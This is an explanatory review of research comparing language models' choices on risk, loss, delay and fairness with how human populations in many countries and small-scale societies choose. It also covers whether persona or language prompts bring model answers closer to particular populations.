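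People paid the rare result least attention three rounds after it appeared, then gradually more, as if they expected it to return. They were also more likely to change options after a surprise, even when it favoured the option they had just chosen. Among people who had chosen A in the first task, 58 per cent switched to B after seeing B lose 10 points, compared with 48 per cent after seeing B win. The models showed neither tendency. Horowitz and Plonsky attribute people's behaviour to a search for patterns, and they suggest testing both people and models on sequences that contain one. If B lost 10 points in exactly every tenth round, people might learn to avoid it then, whereas a chooser who followed the last-round rule never would.

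The human patterns in this experiment come from one online sample, although earlier experiments had found them too. The two models were cheap even in 2024, but some newer models have similar problems. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the ten-year option almost every time when the prompt listed it second, but only about 20 per cent of the time when it came first. The average of about 60 per cent mostly reflects a tendency to pick the second item, though it could be mistaken for a population in which three people in five are patient. Claude Opus 4.7 gave nearly the same answers in either order, so a researcher can't assume that models from one developer share this tendency.

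### One peak where people form groups

Averages also don't show how people divide into groups. In dictator games, many people keep everything and many others give half, as the formula with β predicts. If half of the players give nothing and half give $5, the average gift is $2.50, which nobody gave. A model that gave $2.50 in every run would match the average but behave like none of the players. The models that Cook and colleagues tested mostly clustered around the even split, which reproduces only the group that gives half.

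The same problem arises with loss aversion. A model with a λ of 1.33 in every run would match the median customer of the German car manufacturer, but it would not reproduce the roughly 17 per cent of customers who took every toss.

Chen and colleagues measured this difference by estimating preferences separately for each person and for each run of GPT-3.5-Turbo. The estimates varied widely across people but little across the model's runs. These runs used a temperature of 0, which minimizes variety. Raising it to 1 increased the spread of some estimates but left the averages about the same, so it added noise around one typical chooser without creating new types. Adding models from other developers may not add much variety either. On five of the 14 questions in *Artificial Finance*, all seven models, which came from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, had exactly the same median answer.

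Low spread in a model's answers is weaker evidence for this view than it may appear. If a researcher asked one woman in Ohio the same question 100 times, her answers would also vary less than a population's, but they would still be an American's answers. To show that a model chooses like no human population, a researcher has to show that its typical answer is unusual, which requires comparing it with those of several populations.

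### What "nearest" means

The usual method is a nearest-population comparison. Researchers put the same questions to a model and to samples from several countries or groups, reduce each set of answers to a list of averages or medians, and calculate the distance from the model's list to each of the others. The survey correlation of −.70 in *Which Humans?* is based on such comparisons. The method always identifies a nearest population, even when that population's answers are far from the model's.

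Take two invented countries and an invented model. The first measure is the loss-aversion coefficient, and the second is the share of people, or of runs, that wait for a larger reward:

| | λ | Wait for the larger reward |
|---|---|---|
| Country A | 2.0 | 70% |
| Country B | 1.4 | 40% |
| Model | 1.0 | 95% |

The model's loss aversion of 1.0 is closer to country B's 1.4 than to country A's 2.0, while its patience is closer to country A's. But it is less loss averse and more patient than either country, so it is outside the human range on both measures.

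An overall distance needs a common scale. One option is to divide each difference by the gap between the two countries, which is 0.6 for λ and 30 percentage points for waiting. The distances from the model are then

to A: √((1.0/0.6)² + (25/30)²) = 1.86

to B: √((0.4/0.6)² + (55/30)²) = 1.95

which makes A the nearest country by a small margin. If the researcher decides that loss aversion matters more and counts its squared difference twice, the distances become 2.50 and 2.06, and B is nearest. The choice of winner depends on a decision about weights that has nothing to do with the model.

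The two countries are only √2, or about 1.41, apart on the first scale, so the model is further from its nearest country than the countries are from each other. Calling the model "most like country A" would be true but very misleading. A comparison is much more informative if it also reports how far apart the human populations are and whether the model falls inside their range on each question.

### Seven models and 53 countries

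*Artificial Finance* is the most direct test of this kind for choices. Erdem and Ashok took 14 questions about risk, losses, unknown odds and waiting from an international survey with participants in 53 countries. They asked each of seven models these questions in 100 separate sessions at a temperature of 0.7, and compared the median answers with those of each country. In the prompt, they asked for the model's own preference and said that no calculation was needed.

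The models nevertheless gave answers that look calculated:

| Question | Average value | Median of the models | Median of countries and models together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price for a 60% chance of $100 | $60 | $60 | $13.70 |
| Price for a 90% chance of $100 | $90 | $90 | $27.50 |
| Price for a 60% chance of $10,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 | $100 |
| Payment to avoid a 60% chance of losing $100 | $60 | $60 | $34.20 |
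| Win needed to accept an even chance of losing $25 | $25 | $25 | $50 |
| Sum in one year worth $100 now | – | $105 | $200 |
| Sum in ten years worth $100 now | – | $259 | $1,000 |

The last column combines the seven models with the countries, so the medians for humans alone are, if anything, further from the models. Dividing the required win by the possible loss of $25 gives a λ of 2 in the last column and 1 for the median model. On these questions the models were close to risk neutral, had little or no loss aversion and were very patient.

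Erdem and Ashok then sorted the countries and models into clusters. The models formed one cluster, and Tanzania was the only country in it. This is surprising because the closest countries in the survey comparisons were mostly Western. Erdem and Ashok suggest that their open-ended questions gave the models more freedom than the multiple-choice questions of the World Values Survey. The subject of the questions would explain the difference equally well, since multiplying a probability by a prize gives a definite number, while no such calculation exists for how much to trust one's neighbours.

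How much do the models have in common with Tanzanians? The main analysis used the distance

d = 1 − ρ

where ρ is the correlation between two lists of answers. A correlation compares the pattern of the answers and ignores their level. If the models price three lotteries at $60, $90 and $10 and the people of some country price them at $6, $9 and $1, the correlation is 1 and the distance is 0, although the country's prices are a tenth of the models'. The $6,000 answer could also swamp the others if the researchers correlated raw dollar amounts, and they do not specify whether they did.

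A second analysis, which first put all the questions on a common scale, again placed Tanzania with the models, so the result doesn't depend entirely on the distance measure. Both lay at the far end of a dimension made up mainly of the eight questions about risk. Tanzanian participants therefore seem to resemble the models mostly because they too put high prices on lotteries, though they may not have reached those prices by working out each lottery's average value.

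Another explanation, from Erdem and Ashok, is that the models learned East African judgements from the people who rated their answers. They cite press reports that AI companies recruit many raters in Africa, and that OpenAI used workers in Kenya. But the Kenyan workers in those reports were labelling offensive text, which has little to do with pricing lotteries, and Erdem and Ashok acknowledge that they cannot test the idea without access to the training data. A simpler explanation is that the models worked out their answers by arithmetic.

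Their data also allow a rough check of whether the models were outside the human range. On seven of the eight questions about risk, no country had a median above that of the models. On the eighth, people in at least one country would pay about $88 for a lottery worth $60. People in at least one country also required a smaller win than any of the models did before accepting a possible loss of $25, and people in at least one asked for less than any model did in return for waiting a year. Taken one at a time, most of the models' answers were at the edge of the human range and a few were inside it, but the models are unusual in giving so many extreme answers at once.

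Some details are shaky. One of the two questions on loss aversion is printed with a loss on both sides, so no amount could make the gamble attractive, but the models answered it anyway. Erdem and Ashok also report that four models valued future money more than present money. The amount required for waiting one year would then normally be higher than for waiting ten, but the median answers in the same paper show the opposite. Neither problem affects the lottery prices, which are the clearest result.

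National medians can't show whether any group of people chooses as the models do. Some people in every country presumably work out the average value of a lottery and offer roughly that, but a median hides them if they are a minority. In the study by Fedyk and colleagues, GPT-4 most resembled a subgroup within one country, young investors with high incomes. Accountants or professional gamblers might be closer to the models than any nation is. The match would probably still be partial, because people that careful with lotteries are unlikely to sell their belongings for less than they would pay for them.

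All of these results come from default answers or something close to them. A prompt that describes a person can change a model's choices, and a later experiment on simulated risk attitudes in four cities tests whether naming a place brings those choices closer to the choices of people who live there. Judging that requires knowing how much people's choices differ from place to place.

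## How far choice anomalies differ between human populations

Whose choices a language model has copied matters only if biases differ between populations. Researchers therefore need to check whether an anomaly occurs in every population, whether its size varies and whether its direction ever reverses. Suppose Americans weigh losses twice as heavily as gains, which is a loss-aversion coefficient (λ) of 2.0. A simulated chooser that copied them would overstate people's dislike of losses in a country where λ is 1.3. It would show an anomaly that people do not have where λ is 1.0, and it would get the direction wrong where λ is 0.8, because people there weigh gains more heavily than losses.

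### Risky choices in 19 countries

Prospect theory rests on questions that Kahneman and Tversky put to students and university staff in Israel, Sweden and the United States for their 1979 paper. Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues gave 17 of the 20 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages, changing only the sums of money (*Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, 2020).

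Much of the evidence comes from pairs of questions. In one pair, people choose between a sure 3,000 and an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, and then between a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 and a 20 per cent chance of 4,000. Many take the sure 3,000 and then the 20 per cent chance. If u is the utility of a prize and winning nothing has a utility of zero, the two choices imply

u(3,000) > 0.8u(4,000)

0.2u(4,000) > 0.25u(3,000)

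Multiplying the second line by four gives 0.8u(4,000) > u(3,000), which contradicts the first. This is the certainty effect, an extra preference for guaranteed outcomes.

The 17 questions form 13 such contrasts. When Ruggeri and colleagues pooled the countries, 12 of the 13 appeared, and ten appeared in every country. The other three tested the reflection effect, in which people are cautious over gains but gamble over losses. They appeared in 84, 63 and 16 per cent of the countries.

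The effects were mostly smaller than in 1979. They also varied on every question between countries by more than chance would explain, though four of the contrasts, including two of the three for the certainty effect, showed no clear variation. Participants in mainland China, Hong Kong and Australia showed all 13 contrasts and those in the United States showed 11, so Westerners were not the most biased.

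These counts measure direction more than size, because a single question counted as replicated if significantly more than half of the participants chose the option favoured in 1979. The range of countries was also narrow, with 14 of the 19 in Europe and none in Africa, South Asia or the Middle East.

Rieger, Wang and Hens (2015), in *Risk Preferences Around the World*, found that in all 53 countries they studied, people were on average cautious over gains and inclined to gamble over losses. Their caution varied significantly between countries, depending on economic conditions and culture. The 19-country replication found a weak reflection effect, but the weakness depended on the gamble. In the pair that most often failed to replicate, participants split almost evenly over both the gains and the losses, so there was no preference to reverse. The effect may therefore hold on average over many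 gambles but fail for particular ones, which would reconcile the two results.

### Loss aversion in 53 countries

The same three researchers studied loss aversion in *The Impact of Culture on Loss Aversion* (Wang, Rieger and Hens, 2020), again with a survey in 53 countries. They expected culture to matter because emotions play a part in loss aversion and people express and control emotions differently across cultures. The survey combined lottery questions with Geert Hofstede's questions about national culture. Loss aversion was higher in countries with more individualism, more "power distance" (acceptance of hierarchy) and more "masculinity" (Hofstede's term for an emphasis on competition and achievement).

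It's hard to tell from this whether a Western sample overstates loss aversion. The United States scores high on individualism, which should raise its loss aversion, but fairly low on power distance, which should lower it.

In *Loss Aversion around the World*, Xie, Hwang and Pantelous (2018) estimated loss aversion from how pension funds divided their money between assets in 31 cases from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Their estimates were similar to those Wang and colleagues got from surveys, which makes it less likely that the survey differences come only from how people answer hypothetical questions. But individualism was the only one of Hofstede's dimensions linked to higher loss aversion. Pension managers also invest other people's money under national rules, so a cautious portfolio may reflect regulation.

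Loss aversion may occasionally reverse too. Erdem and Ashok's results imply that in at least one country the median participant would risk losing $25 for an even chance of winning less than $25, which would put λ below 1. This result comes from one question in one country, but it means researchers can't assume that losses weigh more than gains everywhere.

### Waiting for money in 61 countries

Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, tested 13,629 people in 61 countries. Participants first chose between about a tenth of a month's household income now and 10 per cent more in a year ($500 or $550 in the United States). If they took the $500, the later sum rose to $600 and then $750. If they chose to wait, it fell to $510 and then $505. They then answered similar questions about larger sums and about payments they had to make.

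The researchers scored impatience from 0 to 19. National averages ran from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina. But impatience alone is not an anomaly, so they also looked for present bias and four other inconsistencies:

- the magnitude effect, or more patience over large sums than small ones
- gain-loss asymmetry, or discounting gains more steeply than losses
- delay-speedup asymmetry, or a preference that depends on whether the wording describes waiting for extra money or paying to get it sooner
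- subadditivity, or more discounting over two separate years than over the same two years taken together

All five anomalies occurred in every country, and Ruggeri and colleagues conclude that there is "nothing WEIRD" about them. Gain-loss asymmetry was the most common, shown by 40 per cent of participants, and 54 per cent showed at least one anomaly. But the rates varied between countries. Subadditivity, for instance, ranged from 2.7 per cent of participants in Lebanon to 20.7 per cent in New Zealand.

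Present bias was slightly more common in richer countries, but that may be a result of the test. Someone who always takes the money now, because rent is due or prices are rising, never switches and so shows no present bias. Even for people who do discount hyperbolically, the sums matter. With a yearly discount rate k, a person prefers $500 now to $550 in a year if k is above 0.10, and prefers $550 in two years to $500 in one if

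550/(1 + 2k) > 500/(1 + k)

which requires k to be below about 0.11. Only people in that narrow band would switch. The researchers partly solved this by basing the later questions on each participant's earlier answers, but the steps were coarse, so these rates probably understate how many people discount in this way.

### Pens and chocolates in the United States and Japan

*Does cross-modal discounting generalize to non-WEIRD cultures?* (Yamamoto, McDonald and Read, 2025) compares two countries and shows that a taste can differ between them while an anomaly stays the same. The anomaly is the cross-modal effect, in which people mind waiting less when the later reward is a different kind of thing from the earlier one.

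In their first experiment, 768 Americans and 701 Japanese chose between a good today and one in 60 days. Some chose between two identical pens or two identical boxes of chocolates, and others between a pen and chocolates, in either order. Averaging over both orders cancels out any general liking for pens or chocolates. The researchers varied a cash payment attached to one option to find how much extra money people needed to wait:

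| | Same kind of good | Different goods | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans | $5.53 | $3.67 | $1.86 |
| Japanese (100 yen counted as $1) | $2.83 | $0.57 | $2.26 |

The Japanese were much more patient than people in the other country, but the anomaly was about the same size in both. Yamamoto and colleagues suggest that the anomaly is universal because it comes from a basic feature of attention: when the goods differ, people have more to compare and give the delay less weight.

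The evidence that the effect is the same size in both countries is weaker than it looks. The 95 per cent confidence interval around the 40-cent gap ranges from a Japanese effect about $2.10 smaller than the American one to one about $2.90 larger. As a proportion, the effect was much larger in Japan, where different goods cut the required payment by 80 per cent, against 34 per cent in the United States. A second experiment, in which about 200 people per country made all the comparisons, found differences of $0.96 for Americans and $0.60 for Japanese, and the Japanese figure was not significant by itself. But two earlier Japanese trials found significant effects, so the anomaly very likely exists in Japan, even if its exact size is uncertain.

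The difference in patience is much clearer. On the questionnaire of 27 money choices that Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave to language models, the average discount rate was k = 0.038 per day for the Americans and 0.009 for the Japanese. At those rates, $100 in 100 days is worth $21 today to the Americans and $53 to the Japanese. In the second experiment, the American average was 0.025. A model's discount rate can therefore look typical or extreme depending on which country, or which sample from one country, it is compared with. Gemini and Claude, however, had a rate of 0.0016, which is more patient than the average in any of these samples.

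### Ultimatum games in fifteen small-scale societies

The studies so far relied largely on people who could fill in a questionnaire. For *‘Economic Man’ in Cross-cultural Perspective*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues went to fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and small farmers in twelve countries. Across these societies, 564 anonymous pairs each played the ultimatum game once, for real money worth at least a day's wages.

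In the ultimatum game, university students usually offer 40 to 45 per cent of the sum on average and refuse offers of 20 per cent about half the time. Earlier experiments had found little difference between students in different countries. But the Machiguenga, who farm cleared plots of forest in the Peruvian Amazon, offered 26 per cent on average and refused only one of 21 offers, even though ten were low.

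Every society departed from pure self-interest, but the size of the departure varied far more than the student experiments had suggested. A proposer who cared only about money, and expected the responder to be the same, would offer the smallest possible amount. Even the least generous groups offered more than a quarter. Machiguenga responders, however, behaved almost as self-interest predicts and rarely rejected low offers.

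Henrich and colleagues found that people tended to be more generous in societies where they depended more on markets and where daily life rewarded cooperation more. These two features explained a substantial part of the differences between societies, but an individual's sex, age, education or wealth did not consistently predict how that person played. Groups within the same society could also differ. Among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, players in a large camp offered 40 per cent on average and refused four of the five low offers, while offers in small camps averaged 27 per cent.

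Each society usually had its own researcher, so part of the variation could come from how the researchers explained the game. That can't be the whole explanation, because Joseph Henrich worked with both the Machiguenga and the Mapuche, a farming people in Chile, and the Mapuche offered between 30 and 40 per cent. Stakes are also an unlikely explanation, because raising them to as much as three months' income in other experiments changed the results very little.

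### Ownership among the Hadza

The Hadza also provide the clearest case of an anomaly missing from one group. In *Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect*, Apicella, Azevedo and colleagues (2014) offered them the chance to trade an item they had for another. If owning an item doesn't change how much people like it, about half of those given one of two items at random should trade. Hadza in isolated camps showed no endowment effect, but those with more exposure to markets and tourism did, trading only about a quarter of the time, as Lerner (2013) reports in *Penn researchers test economic theory among hunter gatherers*. According to an account on the website Evonomics, living near a trading village reduced the probability of trading by nearly 30 per cent.

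One explanation is that people learn the endowment effect from markets, where buyers and sellers bargain over goods. Another, which Lerner also describes, is that every Hadza feels attached to their possessions, but people in the more isolated, communal camps are under social pressure not to act on that attachment. If people learn the effect from markets, there is no reason to expect it in a simulation of someone who has never used one. If social pressure suppresses the effect, the same person might show it when deciding in private.

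People were not assigned to live near the village, so those who did may already have differed from the rest. But the experiment compares people who share a language and much of their way of life, which rules out many explanations that comparisons between nations leave open. As in the ultimatum results, people with more experience of markets behaved less like *Homo economicus*.

### More variation within countries than between them

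The largest source relevant to whether cultures differ in their biases is the Global Preference Survey, which Falk, Becker and colleagues (2016) present in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*. The polling company Gallup surveyed representative samples in 76 countries, a total of 80,000 people. The researchers chose questions whose answers had earlier been found to predict what people did in experiments for real money. To measure patience, for example, interviewers asked respondents to choose between a sum today and a larger sum in a year, and varied the larger sum over five questions to narrow down the point at which each respondent would switch.

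The survey measures tastes and trust, not anomalies, but it shows how human variation is distributed. Falk and colleagues split the total variance into a part between countries and a part within them:

share between countries = variance of the country averages / total variance

| Preference | Between countries | Within countries |
|---|---|---|
| Patience | 13.5% | 86.5% |
| Altruism | 12.3% | 87.7% |
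| Returning favours | 12.0% | 88.0% |
| Willingness to take risks | 9.0% | 91.0% |
| Trust | 8.2% | 91.8% |
| Punishing unfairness | 7.0% | 93.0% |

Suppose two countries differ in average patience by one standard deviation, a large difference in this survey. If answers are roughly normally distributed, a random person from the more patient country will be more patient than a random person from the other about 78 times in 100. Measurement error accounts for some of the variation within countries, but Falk and colleagues judge it very unlikely that error alone explains why this variation is so much larger than the variation between countries.

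In the 61-country study, differences between countries similarly accounted for only 2 per cent of the variance in the magnitude effect and 8 per cent in present bias. A persona prompt that gives only a nationality, such as "you are Japanese", therefore leaves out most of what distinguishes one person's choices from another's. A simulation that makes every Japanese person patient turns a difference between national averages into a trait that everyone shares.

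But a small share of the variance doesn't mean that countries are nearly the same. Take the two extreme rates of subadditivity, 2.7 per cent in Lebanon and 20.7 per cent in New Zealand, and imagine equal samples from these two countries alone. The overall rate is 11.7 per cent, so the share of the variance between them is

0.09² / (0.117 × 0.883) = 0.078

or about 8 per cent. The anomaly is nearly eight times as common in New Zealand, yet over 90 per cent of the variance is within the countries, because in each of them some people show it and most do not.

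The relevant measure depends on the purpose of the simulation. Knowing a person's country helps little in predicting that person's choice, but when predicting how many people in a country will accept an offer, individual differences largely cancel out and the difference between country averages matters. The Global Preference Survey had 1,000 respondents per country, enough to estimate these averages well, and for each preference at least 78 per cent of country pairs differed significantly. The differences also follow a geographical pattern. The ten most patient countries were all in western Europe or the English-speaking world. The ten most willing to take risks were all in the Middle East or Africa, which fits the high lottery prices that Erdem and Ashok found in Tanzania.

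Researchers who stress the shared pattern and those who stress the differences can therefore both be right about the same data. Ruggeri and colleagues have good evidence that anomalies in choices over time are not confined to Western populations. Henrich's group have equally good evidence that student samples had hidden much of the variation in bargaining. The dispute is over how far each result extends. The 61 countries in Ruggeri's study were not chosen to be as culturally different as possible. Henrich's study included small groups of foragers, who are not typical of a world in which most people buy and sell every day.

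### Translation, stakes and samples

Some differences between countries may come from the experiments themselves, for example from translation. In the largest surveys, one team translated the questions into the local language and another translated them back to catch changes of meaning. Gallup also tested the preference questions in 22 countries. But translation cannot remove differences in grammar. Japanese speakers can use the same verb form for shopping today and tomorrow, while English speakers usually mark the future. Falk and colleagues found that speakers of languages that don't require such marking were more patient, even within the same country, but experiments have not settled whether grammar is the cause.

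A fixed dollar amount is a much larger stake in a poor country than in a rich one, and Zeif and Yechiam found loss aversion only when losses were fairly large. To make stakes comparable, researchers can set each sum as a share of local income, as both the Global Preference Survey and the 61-country study did, but this doesn't correct for inflation. If prices rise by 50 per cent in a year, $550 in a year buys only what about $367 buys now, so taking $500 today is sensible even for a patient person. The Global Preference Survey told people to assume no inflation. The 61-country study did not, and impatience over gains was extreme where inflation was very high. Part of a country's apparent impatience may therefore be a reasonable response to inflation.

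Most of the stakes were also hypothetical. But the ultimatum players and pension funds dealt with real money, so hypothetical stakes do not explain all the differences in fairness and loss aversion.

Unrepresentative samples are the most serious problem, and they can hide differences between populations as easily as create them. Falk and colleagues describe the participants in *Risk Preferences Around the World* as economics students. In the 19-country replication of prospect theory, 67 per cent of all participants and 86 per cent of those in mainland China had a university education. Young graduates in Shanghai and Sydney may choose alike because of their age and education. The 61-country study recruited mainly online, which favours younger, better-educated people, and the researchers removed nearly half of the responses because they were incomplete or failed checks. These exclusions improve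 the data but may also leave out people who found the questions unfamiliar.

Differences in how researchers recruit participants can look like differences between countries. All 13 contrasts appeared in mainland China, Hong Kong and Australia, where no participants were recruited through a paid panel. Paid panels supplied 86 per cent of the American participants. Across the whole replication, paid participants showed a weaker reflection effect than unpaid ones, so the lower American score may be due more to paid recruitment than to nationality.

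### Where a narrow sample misleads most

For someone who takes Western students to represent humanity, the anomalies can be ranked roughly as follows, from most to least misleading:

| Anomaly | Does it occur everywhere tested? | Does its size vary? | Does its direction reverse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Refusing low ultimatum offers | Nearly absent among the Machiguenga | Very much | No sign of it |
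| 2. Endowment effect | Absent in isolated Hadza camps | From none to strong within one people | No sign of it |
| 3. Loss aversion | Probably not | Yes, with culture and method | Possibly in one country |
| 4. Present bias and other anomalies of waiting | Yes, in 61 countries | Moderately | No sign of it |
| 5. Reflection effect | On average, but not for every gamble | Yes | In some paid samples |
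| 6. Certainty effect and gain-loss framing | Yes, in 19 countries | Somewhat | No sign of it |

The ultimatum game ranks first because the evidence covers fifteen societies and student samples had given a false impression of uniformity. The endowment effect could vary just as much, but the evidence comes from only one people. Loss aversion ranks third because cultural differences are hard to separate from differences in method, which can change λ substantially even within one country. The reflection effect ranks near the bottom because its failures to appear depended more on the gamble and the kind of sample than on the country. The last place is the least certain because the 19-country replication included nobody from the kind of society where the ultimatum game and the endowment effect gave such different results.

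The ranking omits status-quo bias because none of these experiments tested it across populations. Kahneman and colleagues argue that it has the same cause as the endowment effect. If so, it may also be weaker among people with little experience of markets, and a model that shows it strongly would predict their choices poorly.

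## Whether personas and languages bring out other populations' choices

A model's default answers can't match every population, because people's choices differ from place to place. A researcher can try to bring out another society's choices by describing one of its members in a persona prompt, or by writing the prompt in its language. If either method works, a slant in the default answers matters much less.

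A simulation of this kind can try to predict a population's average choice (such as the mean offer in an ultimatum game), how much people in that population differ from one another, or what a particular individual will choose. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others, and most of the evidence concerns averages.

### Six simulated societies

The most optimistic claim comes from González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja, in *LLMs Can Model Non-WEIRD Populations*. They built "synthetic cultural agents" for the Hadza, the Machiguenga, the Tsimané (forager-farmers in the Bolivian Amazon), the Aché (hunter-gatherers in Paraguay), the Orma (herders in Kenya) and the Yanomami (forager-farmers in the forests of Venezuela and Brazil). For each people, their software searched the web, picked out the most relevant passages and had a language model write a cultural profile from them. The researchers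 then gave the profile to GPT-3.5 and told it to answer as a representative member of the society.

The agents played the dictator and ultimatum games with $10, which the prompt described as a day's worth of work. GPT-3.5 answered yes or no to each of eleven splits, from nothing to the whole $10, and the researchers repeated every question 100 times. They aimed to reproduce a society's average choices, not the differences between its members.

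González Bonorino and colleagues report that the agents "qualitatively resemble" real people. The profiles certainly changed the answers. In the dictator game, the simulated Machiguenga agreed to give nothing in 20 runs out of 100 and the simulated Aché in only 3. But this doesn't show that the profiles changed the answers in the right direction. The ultimatum game allows a closer comparison:

| Society | People's most common offer | Offer the simulation agreed to most often | Offers people refused | Offers of 10–30% the simulation refused | Even splits the simulation refused |
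|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadza | 30% | 60% | 24% | 77% | 17% |
| Machiguenga | 15% | 60% | 5% | 54% | 43% |
| Tsimané | 25% | 60% or 70% | 0% | 68% | 41% |
| Orma | 30% | 60% | 4% | 72% | 46% |
| Aché | 50% | 60% | 0% | 73% | 39% |
| Yanomami | no data | 50% or 60% | no data | 91% | 63% |

The one clear success is the Hadza, who refuse offers most often among the five peoples with human results. The simulated Hadza also refused more low offers than the other four simulated peoples, though a random guess would pick the right people one time in five. González Bonorino and colleagues describe the simulated Hadza as significantly more likely to refuse low offers than the simulated Tsimané, but their pairwise test gives a corrected p-value of 0.31, far above the usual threshold of 0.05.

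The simulated levels are far from the real ones. The real Tsimané and Aché refused no offers, while the simulated ones refused about 70 per cent of low offers and about 40 per cent of even splits. The real Machiguenga are known for low offers, but the simulated Machiguenga agreed to offer $6 of the $10 in 75 out of 100 runs, more often than any other agent.

GPT-3.5's explanations of its answers suggest one reason. In one run, the simulated Hadza refused an offer of $6 because accepting more than the proposer kept would go against egalitarian values. Real Hadza have a strong ethic of sharing but still make low offers in these games, which few people would guess from a profile that mentions only the ethic. A description of a society's norms may therefore be a poor guide to how its members handle money in an experiment.

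In the dictator game, the simulation reversed the order of generosity between the Hadza and the Tsimané. Real Hadza gave away 20 to 30 per cent on average and real Tsimané 41 per cent, yet the simulated Tsimané agreed to give nothing in 21 runs and the simulated Hadza in 7. These answers are also hard to interpret as offers, because someone who has to divide $10 must find some division acceptable, but the agents accepted only 178 of the 6,600 divisions (under 3 per cent). This may be partly because the prompt was worded as a proposal, in which an experimenter "proposes that you give at most" a certain sum, and the agent was asked whether it accepted.

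The Yanomami agent accepted least often, 4 times in 1,100. González Bonorino and colleagues speculate that the Yanomami see exchange as the start of a relationship with obligations and so might refuse to divide money with a stranger. But the other five agents also refused nearly everything, and nobody has run these games with the Yanomami, so the explanation can't be checked against human results.

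The profiles moved the answers away from a "WEIRD benchmark" that was not typical of Western people either. The benchmark was GPT-3.5 without a profile, which refused almost every ultimatum offer of half or less, whereas Western students refuse offers of 20 per cent only about half the time.

Even a close match would have been difficult to interpret, because the experiments with these societies are famous. GPT-3.5 could have learned the results in training, and a web search for a profile could have turned up pages that describe them. González Bonorino and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not meet the standard of keeping the results to be predicted out of the training text. An earlier version of their paper, *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* (2025), claimed that the agreement with human studies "validates the potential of LLMs in behavioral research", whereas the later version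 calls it an "in-sample proof-of-concept". As a better test, the researchers propose profiling a people nobody has studied, recording the simulated choices and only then running the experiment in the field.

The evidence for the endowment effect is a demonstration rather than an experiment. A simulated Aché person, built with other models, said it would prefer palm pith to guava. The researcher "gave" it the guava and offered to swap it for palm pith, and it declined. That looks like an endowment effect, but it could equally be politeness about a gift. The Hadza would be a much harder test because isolated camps showed no endowment effect and camps near a market showed a strong one. A single profile of "the Hadza" could not reproduce both results.

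### Risk aversion in four cities

*Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had an advantage over the work on small societies because it had real answers from the people described in its prompts. The 64 participants in Sydney, 997 in Hong Kong, 101 in Dhaka and 145 in Nanjing had chosen between lotteries in earlier transport surveys. Each persona prompt gave one participant's age, gender, education, income and city. GPT-4o and o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, answered each question three times, and the majority answer counted.

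Song and colleagues used the answers to estimate the risk-aversion coefficient r, which is higher for more cautious people. The last column below gives the number of questions in which someone with that r would take the riskier option.

| City | r, people | r, GPT-4o | r, o1-mini | Riskier choices implied (people / GPT-4o / o1-mini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.420 | 1.387 | 0.641 | 5 / 0 / 3 of 9 |
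| Hong Kong | 0.765 | 1.620 | 0.509 | 3 / 0 / 5 of 9 |
| Dhaka | 0.310 | 0.825 | 0.802 | 7 / 5 / 5 of 10 |
| Nanjing | 0.130 | 0.357 | 0.229 | 6 / 5 / 5 of 10 |

GPT-4o put the cities in the right order, from Hong Kong as the most cautious to Nanjing as the least, but its r was roughly two to three times too high. How much that matters depends on the questions. One Sydney lottery paid 20 or 0.5 with equal chances, or 10.25 on average. A person with risk aversion r finds it as good as a sure payment of

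[0.5 × 0.5^(1−r) + 0.5 × 20^(1−r)]^(1/(1−r))

which comes to 7.3 at the human r for Sydney, 5.6 at o1-mini's and only 1.7 at GPT-4o's. In Nanjing, GPT-4o's r was nearly three times the human one as well, yet the difference would change the answer to just one question in ten.

GPT-4o's correct order is weaker evidence than it looks, because the lotteries differed between cities. Participants in Dhaka and Nanjing saw ten questions in which the riskier option grew steadily more attractive. Switching to that option at the sixth question implies an r between about 0.15 and 0.41 on the Nanjing list, but between about 0.58 and 0.84 on the Dhaka list. The values for both models fall inside these ranges. The models may therefore have answered much the same way for a graduate in Nanjing and a taxi driver in Dhaka, and the difference in r may come from the different sums of money on the two lists.

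Only Sydney and Hong Kong can be compared directly. The Hong Kong survey used the Sydney lotteries with every sum multiplied by 100, which doesn't affect choices under this utility function. People in Hong Kong were more cautious than people in Sydney. GPT-4o's r was also higher for Hong Kong (1.620) than for Sydney (1.387), but anyone with an r above about 1.36 takes the sure amount in all nine questions, so the two values predict identical choices. With o1-mini, the order of the two cities was reversed.

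o1-mini's values of r were closer than GPT-4o's to the human values in every city, though only barely in Dhaka. This may be due more to calculation than to knowledge of how people in each city choose. The prompt told the models to focus on comparing expected values, which pulls r towards zero, and a reasoning model is well suited to that calculation. All the human values were much nearer to zero than GPT-4o's values for Sydney and Hong Kong. Song and colleagues report no runs that left out the city or the instruction, so we can't tell what either contributed.

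The participants were also not typical of their cities. Everyone in the Dhaka sample was a male taxi driver without a degree, while 86 per cent of the Nanjing sample had one. A model that perfectly simulated the average resident of either city would still not have matched these participants.

### Prompts in other languages

Most people in Hong Kong and Nanjing speak Chinese, so a Chinese prompt might be expected to help. It made the match worse in all four comparisons that Song and colleagues ran:

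| City and model | People | English prompt | Chinese prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, GPT-4o | 0.765 | 1.620 | 1.654 |
| Hong Kong, o1-mini | 0.765 | 0.509 | 0.390 |
| Nanjing, GPT-4o | 0.130 | 0.357 | 0.951 |
| Nanjing, o1-mini | 0.130 | 0.229 | 0.250 |

Three of the changes are small, but GPT-4o's r for Nanjing rose from 0.357 to 0.951. Someone with an r of 0.951 would take the riskier option in three of the ten questions, compared with five at 0.357 and six at the human value. Song and colleagues suggest that the models learned mostly from English and miss cultural cues in Chinese. That would explain why prompting in Chinese doesn't help, but not why it makes GPT-4o so much more cautious. The Chinese prompt was translated from the English one, so its wording may differ from that of a survey written in Chinese.

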